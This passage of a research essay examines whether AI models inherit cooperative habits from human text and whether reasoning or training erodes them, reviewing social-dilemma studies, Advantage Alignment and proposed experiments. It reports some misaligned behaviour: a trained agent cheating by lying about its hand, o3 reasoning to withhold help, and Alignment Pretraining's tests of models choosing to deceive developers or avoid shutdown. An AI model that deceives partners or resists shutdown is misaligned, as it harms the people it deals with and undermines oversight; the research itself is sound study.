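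When the model couldn't keep any points for itself, the label alone often had a large effect. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's favoritism was 6.2 points higher when it could see the labels, but this difference fell to 1.8 when it could keep points. Across the 12 models with large effects, the median difference fell from about 6 points to about 2. Chen suggests that having no points of its own at stake encourages a model to act out its group membership, so the larger effect may reflect role-play more than preference.

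Examples of others' behavior had a stronger influence. After ten rounds in which each group tended to favor its own members, most models favored their own group much more strongly, even when dealing with strangers who shared their label. When Chen replaced this history with one in which the groups treated each other equally, the favoritism almost disappeared. When the history showed a model's own group favoring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models favored the other group too. A text predictor given about 30 lines of Blue helping Blue should predict another. But people also conform to their groups, so the models could have inherited this conformity from human text.

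The newest models Chen tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no favoritism, with or without the ten rounds. Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. Astra still took sides when Chen gave it a scripted history of two polarized groups, so it can follow a biased example even though it showed almost no bias without one.

Chen's experiment also provides some evidence of generosity. In one-off decisions where the models could keep points and had no history to go on, most kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of the ten and gave the rest away. People in dictator games give away about 28% on average, which would mean keeping 7.2 points. Ana would keep all ten, so this is a better sign of an inherited habit than anything in CoopEval, which instructed the models to be selfish. However, a prompt that offers two recipients may also suggest to a model that it is supposed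 to give them something.

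## Do cooperative habits survive reasoning and further training?

A language model that picked up cooperative habits from human text could still lose them by reasoning its way out of them or through further training.

### Could an agent think its way out of kindness?

Soares expects reflection to destroy whatever kindness an AI acquires. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he imagines an AI that is kind when it reasons about particular people but recommends ruthless moves when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. Once the AI starts looking for conflicts within itself, it notices this one. It might decide that the game theory is right, remove its kindness and find other ways to win allies.

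Soares also imagines an AI whose kindness depends on seeing a smiling person in front of its camera. When it discovers that it doesn't care about people it can't see, it could extend its kindness to them or conclude that the kindness was arbitrary and drop it. He admits that each of these examples is implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind settles its internal conflicts can lead to large differences in what it does.

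One reply is that an agent that values kindness has a reason to protect it. Suppose someone offers Carla a pill that would stop her caring about strangers. She judges the offer by what she cares about now, and she can foresee that after taking the pill she would keep the next wallet she found. If the pill would gain her 2 points and lose strangers 6, she refuses it as long as she values a stranger's point at more than a third of her own. Ben's habit is less protected. If he examined it, he might find no reason to keep it except that breaking it feels bad, and a pill could remove that feeling.

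Game theory gives Carla no reason to stop caring either. Players use it to work out how to pursue their goals, whatever those are. If Carla cares enough about the other player, cooperating is her best move. The AI in Soares's example would have good grounds to drop its kindness only if it had valued kindness as a means to something else.

But this reply assumes the concern is active when the agent decides. If an AI is kind only when it thinks about a particular person, its kindness may not affect its decisions about how to redesign itself. The reply is therefore convincing for a general concern like Carla's, but much less so for a patchwork of habits.

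### Thinking before choosing

Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether language models cooperate less when they reason before choosing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title and main game from Rand's experiments on hurried donors. Each member of a group of four decides whether to contribute to a common pot that returns only half of each contribution to the giver.

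When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it wrote out five or six steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%.

The researchers then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four developers, again with 100 trials for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who would receive double. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points to divide.

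| Model | Contributed to the pot | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 95 | 50 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 16 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 96 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 3 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 100 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93 | 96 | 32 |

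GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so other training differences could explain part of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because extended thinking can be switched on or off in the same model, and its contributions fell only from 99 to 93. However, GPT-4o's decline also happened within a single model. GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to be selfish.

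A model that cooperates less may still be just as concerned about the other player. In a game played only once, a player who wants points does best by keeping them, and a model that reasons well will find that move more often. It may also treat the question as a game theory exercise whose expected answer is defection.

The dictator game suggests that the reasoning models hadn't become purely selfish. Ana would give nothing, but the models gave between 28 and 42 points on average, about as much as people typically give or more. An agent that cares about equal outcomes would share with a partner who has nothing, yet it might keep its points in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players start with 100. So a model that defects could still have a sense of fairness.

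It is also unclear that defecting was the correct choice. The prompts described future interaction as "uncertain", and Delton's simulations showed that agents who can't rule out another meeting may do better by cooperating. When Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds under similar uncertainty, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned. o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o, so it wasn't defecting every time.

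### Newer models

All the models in the table are now out of date, and studies of their successors don't show a general decline in cooperation as reasoning improves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%.

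Cooperation also changed in opposite directions at different companies, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano but rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Yet Li and Shirado had found that Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 out of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so the wording of the prompt, the choice of partners and the number of rounds can evidently matter as much as whether a model reasons.

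Affonso's last rounds are more informative than the averages, because the models knew that each game would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. This is how Ana would play. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. But it takes only one step to see that nothing follows the last round, so a habit or a concern seems more likely than a failure to calculate. Cooperation in the last round can't distinguish a habit from a concern.

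De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, also found that some newer models defected in the last round while others kept cooperating. They added a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. Older models didn't always cooperate even there, whereas GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 almost always did. Better reasoning can therefore increase cooperation when cooperation is plainly in the player's interest. But the researchers caution that the older and newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training.

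Some reasoning does seem uncooperative in a way that correct play doesn't easily explain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. It found explicit reasons to withhold help or bargain with it in 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3, but in none of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 Mini almost never reasoned this way, but it still did badly because it lacked the skill to cooperate well.

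These experiments are weak evidence about whether an AI would abandon its values on reflection. A model that reasons about a public goods game is choosing a move, and it can take its goal from the prompt or from the usual goal of such puzzles. Reflecting on its values would mean asking whether to care about the other players. Carla could spend an hour deciding how best to return a wallet without asking whether she should care about its owner. Reasoning in a game also leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so it starts the next conversation with the same habits, whereas the AI that Soares imagines changes itself permanently.

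The experiments are still somewhat relevant to his argument. If a few steps of reasoning can override a habit, the habit has little influence over the model's deliberation, so it might not survive if the model ever examined its values.

### Training agents to earn their own points

Piche and colleagues further trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three repeated social dilemmas, using a version of GRPO that rewarded each agent only for its own points. Each model played against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts labelled the moves A and B and did not name the game. Every model at first earned more than constant defection would have, then drifted towards constant defection.

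The other two games were about dividing items. In Trust-and-Split, two agents share ten coins each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which agent values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1 point. The agents exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

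The trained agents told each other the truth about their hands, then each asked for all ten coins. If both do this every round, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 points. They would average 50 if the agent who values the coins less asked for none, because the other would then earn 100.

Llama and Gemma played the two dividing games badly from the start and went straight to greedy play. The Qwen models did better, but only briefly. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore the clearest case of training removing a cooperative habit. The agents ended up playing it badly even by their own standard, earning 1 point a round when they could have earned 3. Like the small networks trained from scratch, each agent learned as though its partner would stay the same.

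It is less clear how deep the change went. In one of the dividing games, the prompt told agents to maximize their own points, so the training may have affected how they follow that instruction more than how they treat people elsewhere. The training also changed only a small set of added parameters, so removing them would restore the old behavior.

### Changing the reward, or the learning rule

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen agents on the sum of both agents' points. This makes an agent value its partner's points as highly as its own, like a Carla with a = 1. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum. The model, game and optimizer were the same as before, so the change in reward caused the different result.

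These agents were easy to exploit, however. When paired with a greedy agent, they earned 17.5 points a round while the greedy agent earned 50.6. An agent that values its partner's score as much as its own has no reason to punish the partner just for taking the larger share.

The researchers therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for language models, unlike LOLA. An ordinary policy gradient makes each action more or less likely depending on its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than average. Advantage Alignment replaces this number with

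Aₜ + βγBₜ Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ,

where the sum covers every earlier round k.

- Aₜ is the advantage of the agent's action in round t for the agent itself. If this were the only term, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning.
- Bₜ is the advantage for the partner in the same round, so it is positive when the partner did better than average.
- The sum adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly.
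- γ is slightly less than 1, so recent rounds count for more than distant ones.
- β sets how much weight the additional term gets.

Suppose the agent does its partner a favor, so that Aₜ is −1 and Bₜ is 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. If the only earlier round went well for the agent, with an advantage of 3, the sum is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The additional term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2.7, or about 3.6, which brings the total to about 2.6, so training makes the favor more likely. If the earlier round had gone badly, with an advantage of −3, the total would be about −4.6 and training would make the favor less likely. The rule therefore rewards agents for helping their partners when earlier rounds went well for the agent and for hurting them when earlier rounds went badly.

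This resembles tit for tat, which is roughly what the agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with one another and with a program that always cooperated, and they lost out only in the first round against a program that always defected. The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| What training rewarded | With the same kind of agent | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
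|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own points, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on summed rewards scored highest when paired with cooperators. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored somewhat lower in those pairings but were better protected against greedy partners. They also took some advantage of generous partners, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. They had learned to return favors, which is different from caring about the partner.

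Their reciprocity did make cooperation worthwhile for others. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new, purely self-interested agent against it, the new agent learned to cooperate. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to cheat. In some games, the new agent claimed that it valued the coins more because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

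Advantage Alignment was not reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text. Training needed access to both agents' advantages, although the finished agents did not. Setting β to 0 removed the term that the researchers had added, and every run became greedy, so the cooperation depended on that term.

### From base model to assistant

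Most developers don't train their models on prisoner's dilemmas, so ordinary post-training is a better guide to what happens to inherited habits in practice. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed seven families of small open models through three stages: the base model after pretraining, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and an "aligned" version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and showed either the last two rounds or the last 40.

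Seeing more history reduced cooperation, an effect the researchers call the memory curse. On average across six of the games, the drop was about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in aligned ones. Most of this increase therefore appeared after fine-tuning but before any training on preferences or rewards.

The table shows how much the families differed. The middle columns give the percentage of contributions in a public goods game with 40 rounds visible, where each point contributed returned 0.8 points to the giver. The last column gives the percentage-point change in cooperation across the six games when models could see 40 rounds instead of two.

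| Family | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned | Effect of longer history (base / fine-tuned / aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 16.1 | +1.7 / −13.5 / −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 99.8 | 40.7 | 34.1 | 0.0 / −16.1 / −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6 | 35.6 | 3.8 | +0.9 / −5.6 / −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 54.4 | −7.6 / −2.3 / −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16.8 | 63.9 | 50.7 | −6.0 / −10.9 / −19.7 |
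| Llama/Tülu 3 | 98.5 | 50.6 | 45.4 | +1.4 / −6.0 / −12.9 |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 47.9 | 56.8 | 90.6 | +1.3 / −2.4 / −4.4 |

Post-training lowered contributions in four model families and raised them in three, so it doesn't always make models less cooperative. But the memory curse grew in every family except InternLM2.

The very high scores of some base models are poor evidence of inherited kindness. Three of them contributed at least 98% of the time whether each point returned 0.8 or 0.4 to the giver, although the giver lost three times as much per point in the second case. These models may have favored one answer regardless of the payoffs. As the return fell from 0.8 to 0.4, average contributions dropped by about 3 points in base models and 10 in post-trained ones. Part of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from models starting to respond to the payoffs, as both Carla and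 Ana would.

A longer record can hurt cooperation by keeping old defections visible. Suppose three players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds. A record of the last two rounds will show at least one defection 6% of the time, and a record of the last 40 will show one 70% of the time. A model that defects whenever it sees a defection will therefore defect much more often with the longer record, and its partners, which are copies of it, will respond the same way. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop of this kind but haven't shown that it explains their results.

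They also tested whether the models were calculating. They gave each model the same record and said either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. Ana would cooperate less in the final round. In the public goods game, though, the models contributed 74% of the time in the final round and 73% when the game was likely to continue. But in a game about sharing a limited resource, the models showed more restraint when another round was likely, by 6 points in base models, 14 in fine-tuned models and 25 in aligned ones. Post-training seems to have made the models more strategic in that game, but not in general.

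In the final round of the public goods game, a selfish player earns more by keeping the points, whatever the others did before. Yet showing models the record of past behavior lowered their contributions by about 16 points in fine-tuned models and 12 in aligned ones, with large differences between model families. This looks more like a habit of matching what others have done than a calculation, although hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could have affected the results.

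A single decision can be a misleading measure of what training did. Aligned models contributed about 9 points more than fine-tuned ones in one-off public goods games, but the difference disappeared in repeated play. Later training can also restore some cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven training stages and found that a round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised its cooperation in both single and repeated games. However, a longer record still reduced its cooperation more than it had in the base model.

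## What experiment would tell the possibilities apart?

Nobody has yet changed only the optimizer in a social dilemma. Comparing humans with language models doesn't isolate it, because they also differ in architecture, experience and what they know at the start. Laboratory comparisons come closer. Hoy and colleagues compared two optimizers, but they used a model trained on human text and tasks without partners. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems, but they used evolution and gradient descent for different purposes. Their successful agents also passed on what they had learned, which genes can't do.

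### Twelve kinds of training

A better experiment would place the same kind of agent in the same social environment and vary three things independently. The agents start from random parameters and meet in pairs. An agent that helps loses 1 point, and its partner gains 4. Six in ten meetings lead to a long relationship, and the rest end after one round. An agent can spend points to find out which kind of meeting it is in.

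The optimizer comes in three versions:

- Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the agent's network.
- Evolution mutates and selects every parameter of the same network.
- Evolution mutates a small genome, perhaps a hundredth of the network's size, which sets the network's starting connections and the way it learns during its life.

Comparing gradient descent with evolution on the full network isolates the effect of the optimizer. Using a small genome adds both a bottleneck and lifetime learning, so it needs controls. One control would train the genome with gradient descent. Another would evolve a genome large enough to specify every connection, while the agents still learned during their lives.

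Each optimizer would run with low and high assortment, and with a small and a large penalty for deliberation, for a total of twelve conditions, not counting controls. An agent might lose 0.05 points for finding out about a meeting under the small penalty and 0.6 under the large one.

Assortment is the hardest part to make fair. Sorting agents by type before they play helps evolution but not a policy gradient learner, so evolution would do better for a reason that has little to do with how it searches. The matchmaker should instead pair agents according to their last few moves, so that they get better partners soon after they help. This gives Ana a reason to help too, so the tests after training must use random partners.

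Suppose a share r of an agent's partners use its own strategy. If the agent switches from helping to defecting in single games, it saves 1 point but loses 4r points, because those partners switch too. Finding out whether a meeting is single is therefore worth at most 0.4 × (1 − 4r) points. With random partners (r = 0), that is 0.4 points, so selection should favor agents that give up 0.05 points to check but refuse to give up 0.6. At r = 0.3 the value is negative, so selection should favor helping without checking in both cases.

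*Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) describes simulated populations of 100 agents who met only their neighbors. Having fewer neighbors made agents more likely to meet others with the same strategy, which led them to cooperate more by intuition and deliberate less. With fewer than four neighbors, cooperation won no matter how rare repeated games were. But each strategy consisted of four numbers, and selection was the only optimizer, so a large network trained by gradient descent might not follow the same pattern.

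The amount of training can also change which method scores higher. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on chemistry questions, evolution strategies reached 68.1% after 100 steps and 76.5% after 300, while the gradient method reached 74.9%. The social experiment should therefore compare agents at several points in training, including points where they earn equal rewards.

### Telling a habit from a calculation

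After training, the researchers would freeze the agents and tell them that a meeting will last one round. An agent might keep helping only because it doesn't understand this, so the researchers could also give the same signal in a task without partners, such as planting seeds that ripen only if the game continues. If an agent stops planting when it sees the signal but still helps its partner, it is using a cooperative shortcut.

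Testing agents with an unfamiliar partner can help tell Ben from Carla. Suppose agents learn to help by pushing food across a table to partners that all look alike. In the test, the partner looks different, and the food falls into a pit if the agent pushes it. The agent can feed the partner by pulling a lever instead, and it has already seen what the lever does. Ben may push the food anyway, or do nothing because the partner doesn't trigger his habit. Carla pulls the lever, and Ana keeps the food.

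The next test is whether agents keep helping once it no longer brings reward. Learning would resume in a world where nobody returns a favor, and the researchers would count the steps until helping fell by half. Any habit takes some time to fade, so they would compare that count with the count for a solitary habit that used to bring the same reward, such as visiting a feeder that is now empty. With a small genome, they would measure the decline both within a lifetime and across generations, because an inherited drive could keep agents helping all their lives and still disappear as the population evolves.

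Behavior alone may not reveal whether the agent calculates payoffs, so the researchers would also look inside the network for an estimate of what each move will earn. Finding one wouldn't show that the agent's choices depend on it, because many policy gradient methods train a network to predict reward as part of learning. The researchers would have to change the estimate and see whether the agent's choice changes too.

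*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) shows why this step matters. The researchers trained copies of a language model on documents that described the users of AI chatbots as either helpful or exploitative. The difference between the copies' internal activity lined up with roles such as altruist at one end and saboteur at the other. But pushing the models along a combined persona direction changed how much money they sent in a trust game by at most nine cents, so the match with these roles may not explain their behavior.

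### What each position predicts

| Position | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent misses what evolution finds | Agents trained by gradient descent stop helping when defection is safe, even where evolved agents continue | They go on helping about as often as evolved agents, including with unfamiliar partners |
| The environment matters more than the optimizer | All three versions give similar results, and unchecked helping increases with assortment and the price of checking | The optimizers give very different results in the same environment |
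| A small genome favors simple, general motives | Small-genome agents help unfamiliar partners more than agents from either full-network version | They help only familiar partners, or the full-network agents do just as well |
| Sympathy comes from modelling others as oneself | Agents that use one model for themselves and others pull the lever, whatever the optimizer | They predict partners well but don't help, or stop helping as their predictions improve |

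Yudkowsky and Soares hold something like the view in the top row, but they doubt that a second run of evolution would produce kindness. If none of the twelve conditions produced kindness, neither they nor their critics would have much reason to change their minds, because the simulated world might lack something that cooperation needs. The comparison becomes informative once at least one group of evolved agents acquires a shortcut.

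The experiment also needs many runs. Soares, restating Christiano's position, contrasted a 10% chance of kindness with a 0.1% chance. In 50 runs, a 10% chance would produce at least one population of kind agents 99.5% of the time, while a 0.1% chance would do so only 5% of the time. Twenty runs without a success would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. Small agents suit this test because they take little compute to train, so researchers can train them hundreds of times.

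Researchers have already built versions of the small genome, though without any partners to cooperate with. Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network to build a larger one that recognized handwritten digits. The larger network then learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from random parameters. A small genome might likewise produce a habit that helps with familiar partners but hinders cooperation with new ones. The experiment also doesn't compare optimizers, since the researchers used gradient descent in place of evolution as well as for learning.

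*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the idea to networks with memory and reports that the compressed versions performed as well as directly trained ones. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) is closer to the version with a learning brain, because it evolves a small set of rules by which a larger network learns. The new step would be to put such agents into a social dilemma.

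### Changing what a model reads

To test inheritance, researchers would keep the optimizer fixed and vary the text. They would pretrain copies of one model from random parameters on four versions of the same collection:

- the original text;
- the text without its cooperative material;
- the text without an equal amount of unrelated material, to show what losing text does by itself;
- the text with its motives rewritten, so that people return wallets because of cameras and finder's fees.

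All the copies would then get the same further training and the same tests, including those for human-like errors. If models learn Ben's habit from stories about people like him, the copy whose stories were only about people like Ana should be more likely to keep the wallet when nobody is watching.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something similar with text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, then asked each what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations with one acceptable and one misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before post-training. The researchers added documents describing situations like those in the middle column, but wrote none for the questions in the last column.

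| Pretraining text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effects partly persisted after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. However, the model trained on extra bad examples, which had done worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, also did better than it afterward. Researchers who tested the models only before or only after post-training would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other stage.

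These models learned what AI systems do in stories, which is different from absorbing human habits of fairness. Filtering human cooperation out of the pretraining text would also be much harder. The filter for AI flagged 9.3% of that text, whereas people cooperate in most novels and news reports. A model trained without any examples of cooperation might defect because it didn't understand what the other player wanted. Tice and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their filtered model, which was trained on almost no examples of AI in high-stakes situations. Rewriting the motives would avoid much of this problem, since the training text would still show people helping one another.

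Kumar, Eilender and Anderson have tried such rewriting on a small scale. They generated four sets of about 12,000 documents from the same everyday tasks, changing only the users' predominant motive. In one set, for example, researchers use AI to make scientific findings accessible, and in another they use it to mislead funders. They then further trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each set.

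Copies that had read about exploitative users became suspicious of people in particular. Each copy had $10 and could send some of it to a partner, who would receive three times as much and could return a share. The copies sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Ana would treat the two alike, since she cares only about how much is likely to come back. The copies seem to have learned something closer to resentment than to a calculation, although the difference could also be explained if they expect people to get worse.

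The same copies also took part in a fishing game in which five agents share a lake. The fish left each month double, up to 100 tons, so the lake lasts if each agent takes ten tons a month. With one exploitative copy among four ordinary agents, none of 15 groups kept the lake going for a year. With one copy that had read about helpful users, 14 of 15 did. The exploitative copy also served its own interests badly. In one run it tried to take 30, 12, 12 and 15 tons before the lake collapsed, a total of 69, when it could have taken 120 over the year at ten tons a month. Text can evidently teach a model an uncooperative shortcut too.

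But this model had read ordinary human text before the experiment began, so the results show that descriptions of people can change a cooperative habit, not whether they created it. Groups made up entirely of copies that had read about kind users kept the lake going in only 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the original model did so in all five. This may be partly because the additional training had damaged some of the copies' other abilities.

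Researchers would also need to choose the shared post-training carefully. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion added partway through a model's training weakened more under later training in helpfulness than under training in coding. If post-training erased the habit in every copy, it would hide a real difference in what the copies inherited. Researchers could guard against this by comparing the models' internal activity before and after that stage. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate patterns for five kinds of moral concern in base models, so such patterns can be measured before post-training.

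### From small agents to large models

If small agents trained by gradient descent acquired a robust shortcut, that would refute the claim that gradient descent can't find one, but it wouldn't show that larger agents would find it too. In the two games that Leibo and colleagues used, network size affected cooperation in opposite directions. Running the twelve conditions at several sizes would show whether a result gets stronger or weaker as networks grow, though a trend among small networks could still reverse in larger ones.

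A large model can also calculate much better than a small agent, often with little effort, so the conditions where deliberation takes little effort are more relevant. If shortcuts appeared only when checking took a lot of effort, we would have little reason to expect them in a system that can work out the payoffs almost effortlessly.

Language models of about the same size can behave differently in the same experiment. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson repeated their experiments with an OLMo model that also has about 32 billion parameters. Most of the main results held, but groups of the original OLMo model collapsed the lake half the time even without an exploitative agent. It is hard to average out such differences in pretraining experiments because they need so much computing. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which was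 too much for them to repeat the runs and measure how much the results varied by chance.

A cheaper intermediate experiment would train a pretrained language model on the social dilemmas and compare evolution strategies with a policy gradient method, as Hoy and colleagues did for puzzles and chemistry. It would show which optimizer is more likely to preserve an inherited habit once defection starts to earn more reward, under conditions much closer to how developers train their models. It couldn't test whether either optimizer would rediscover the habit from scratch.
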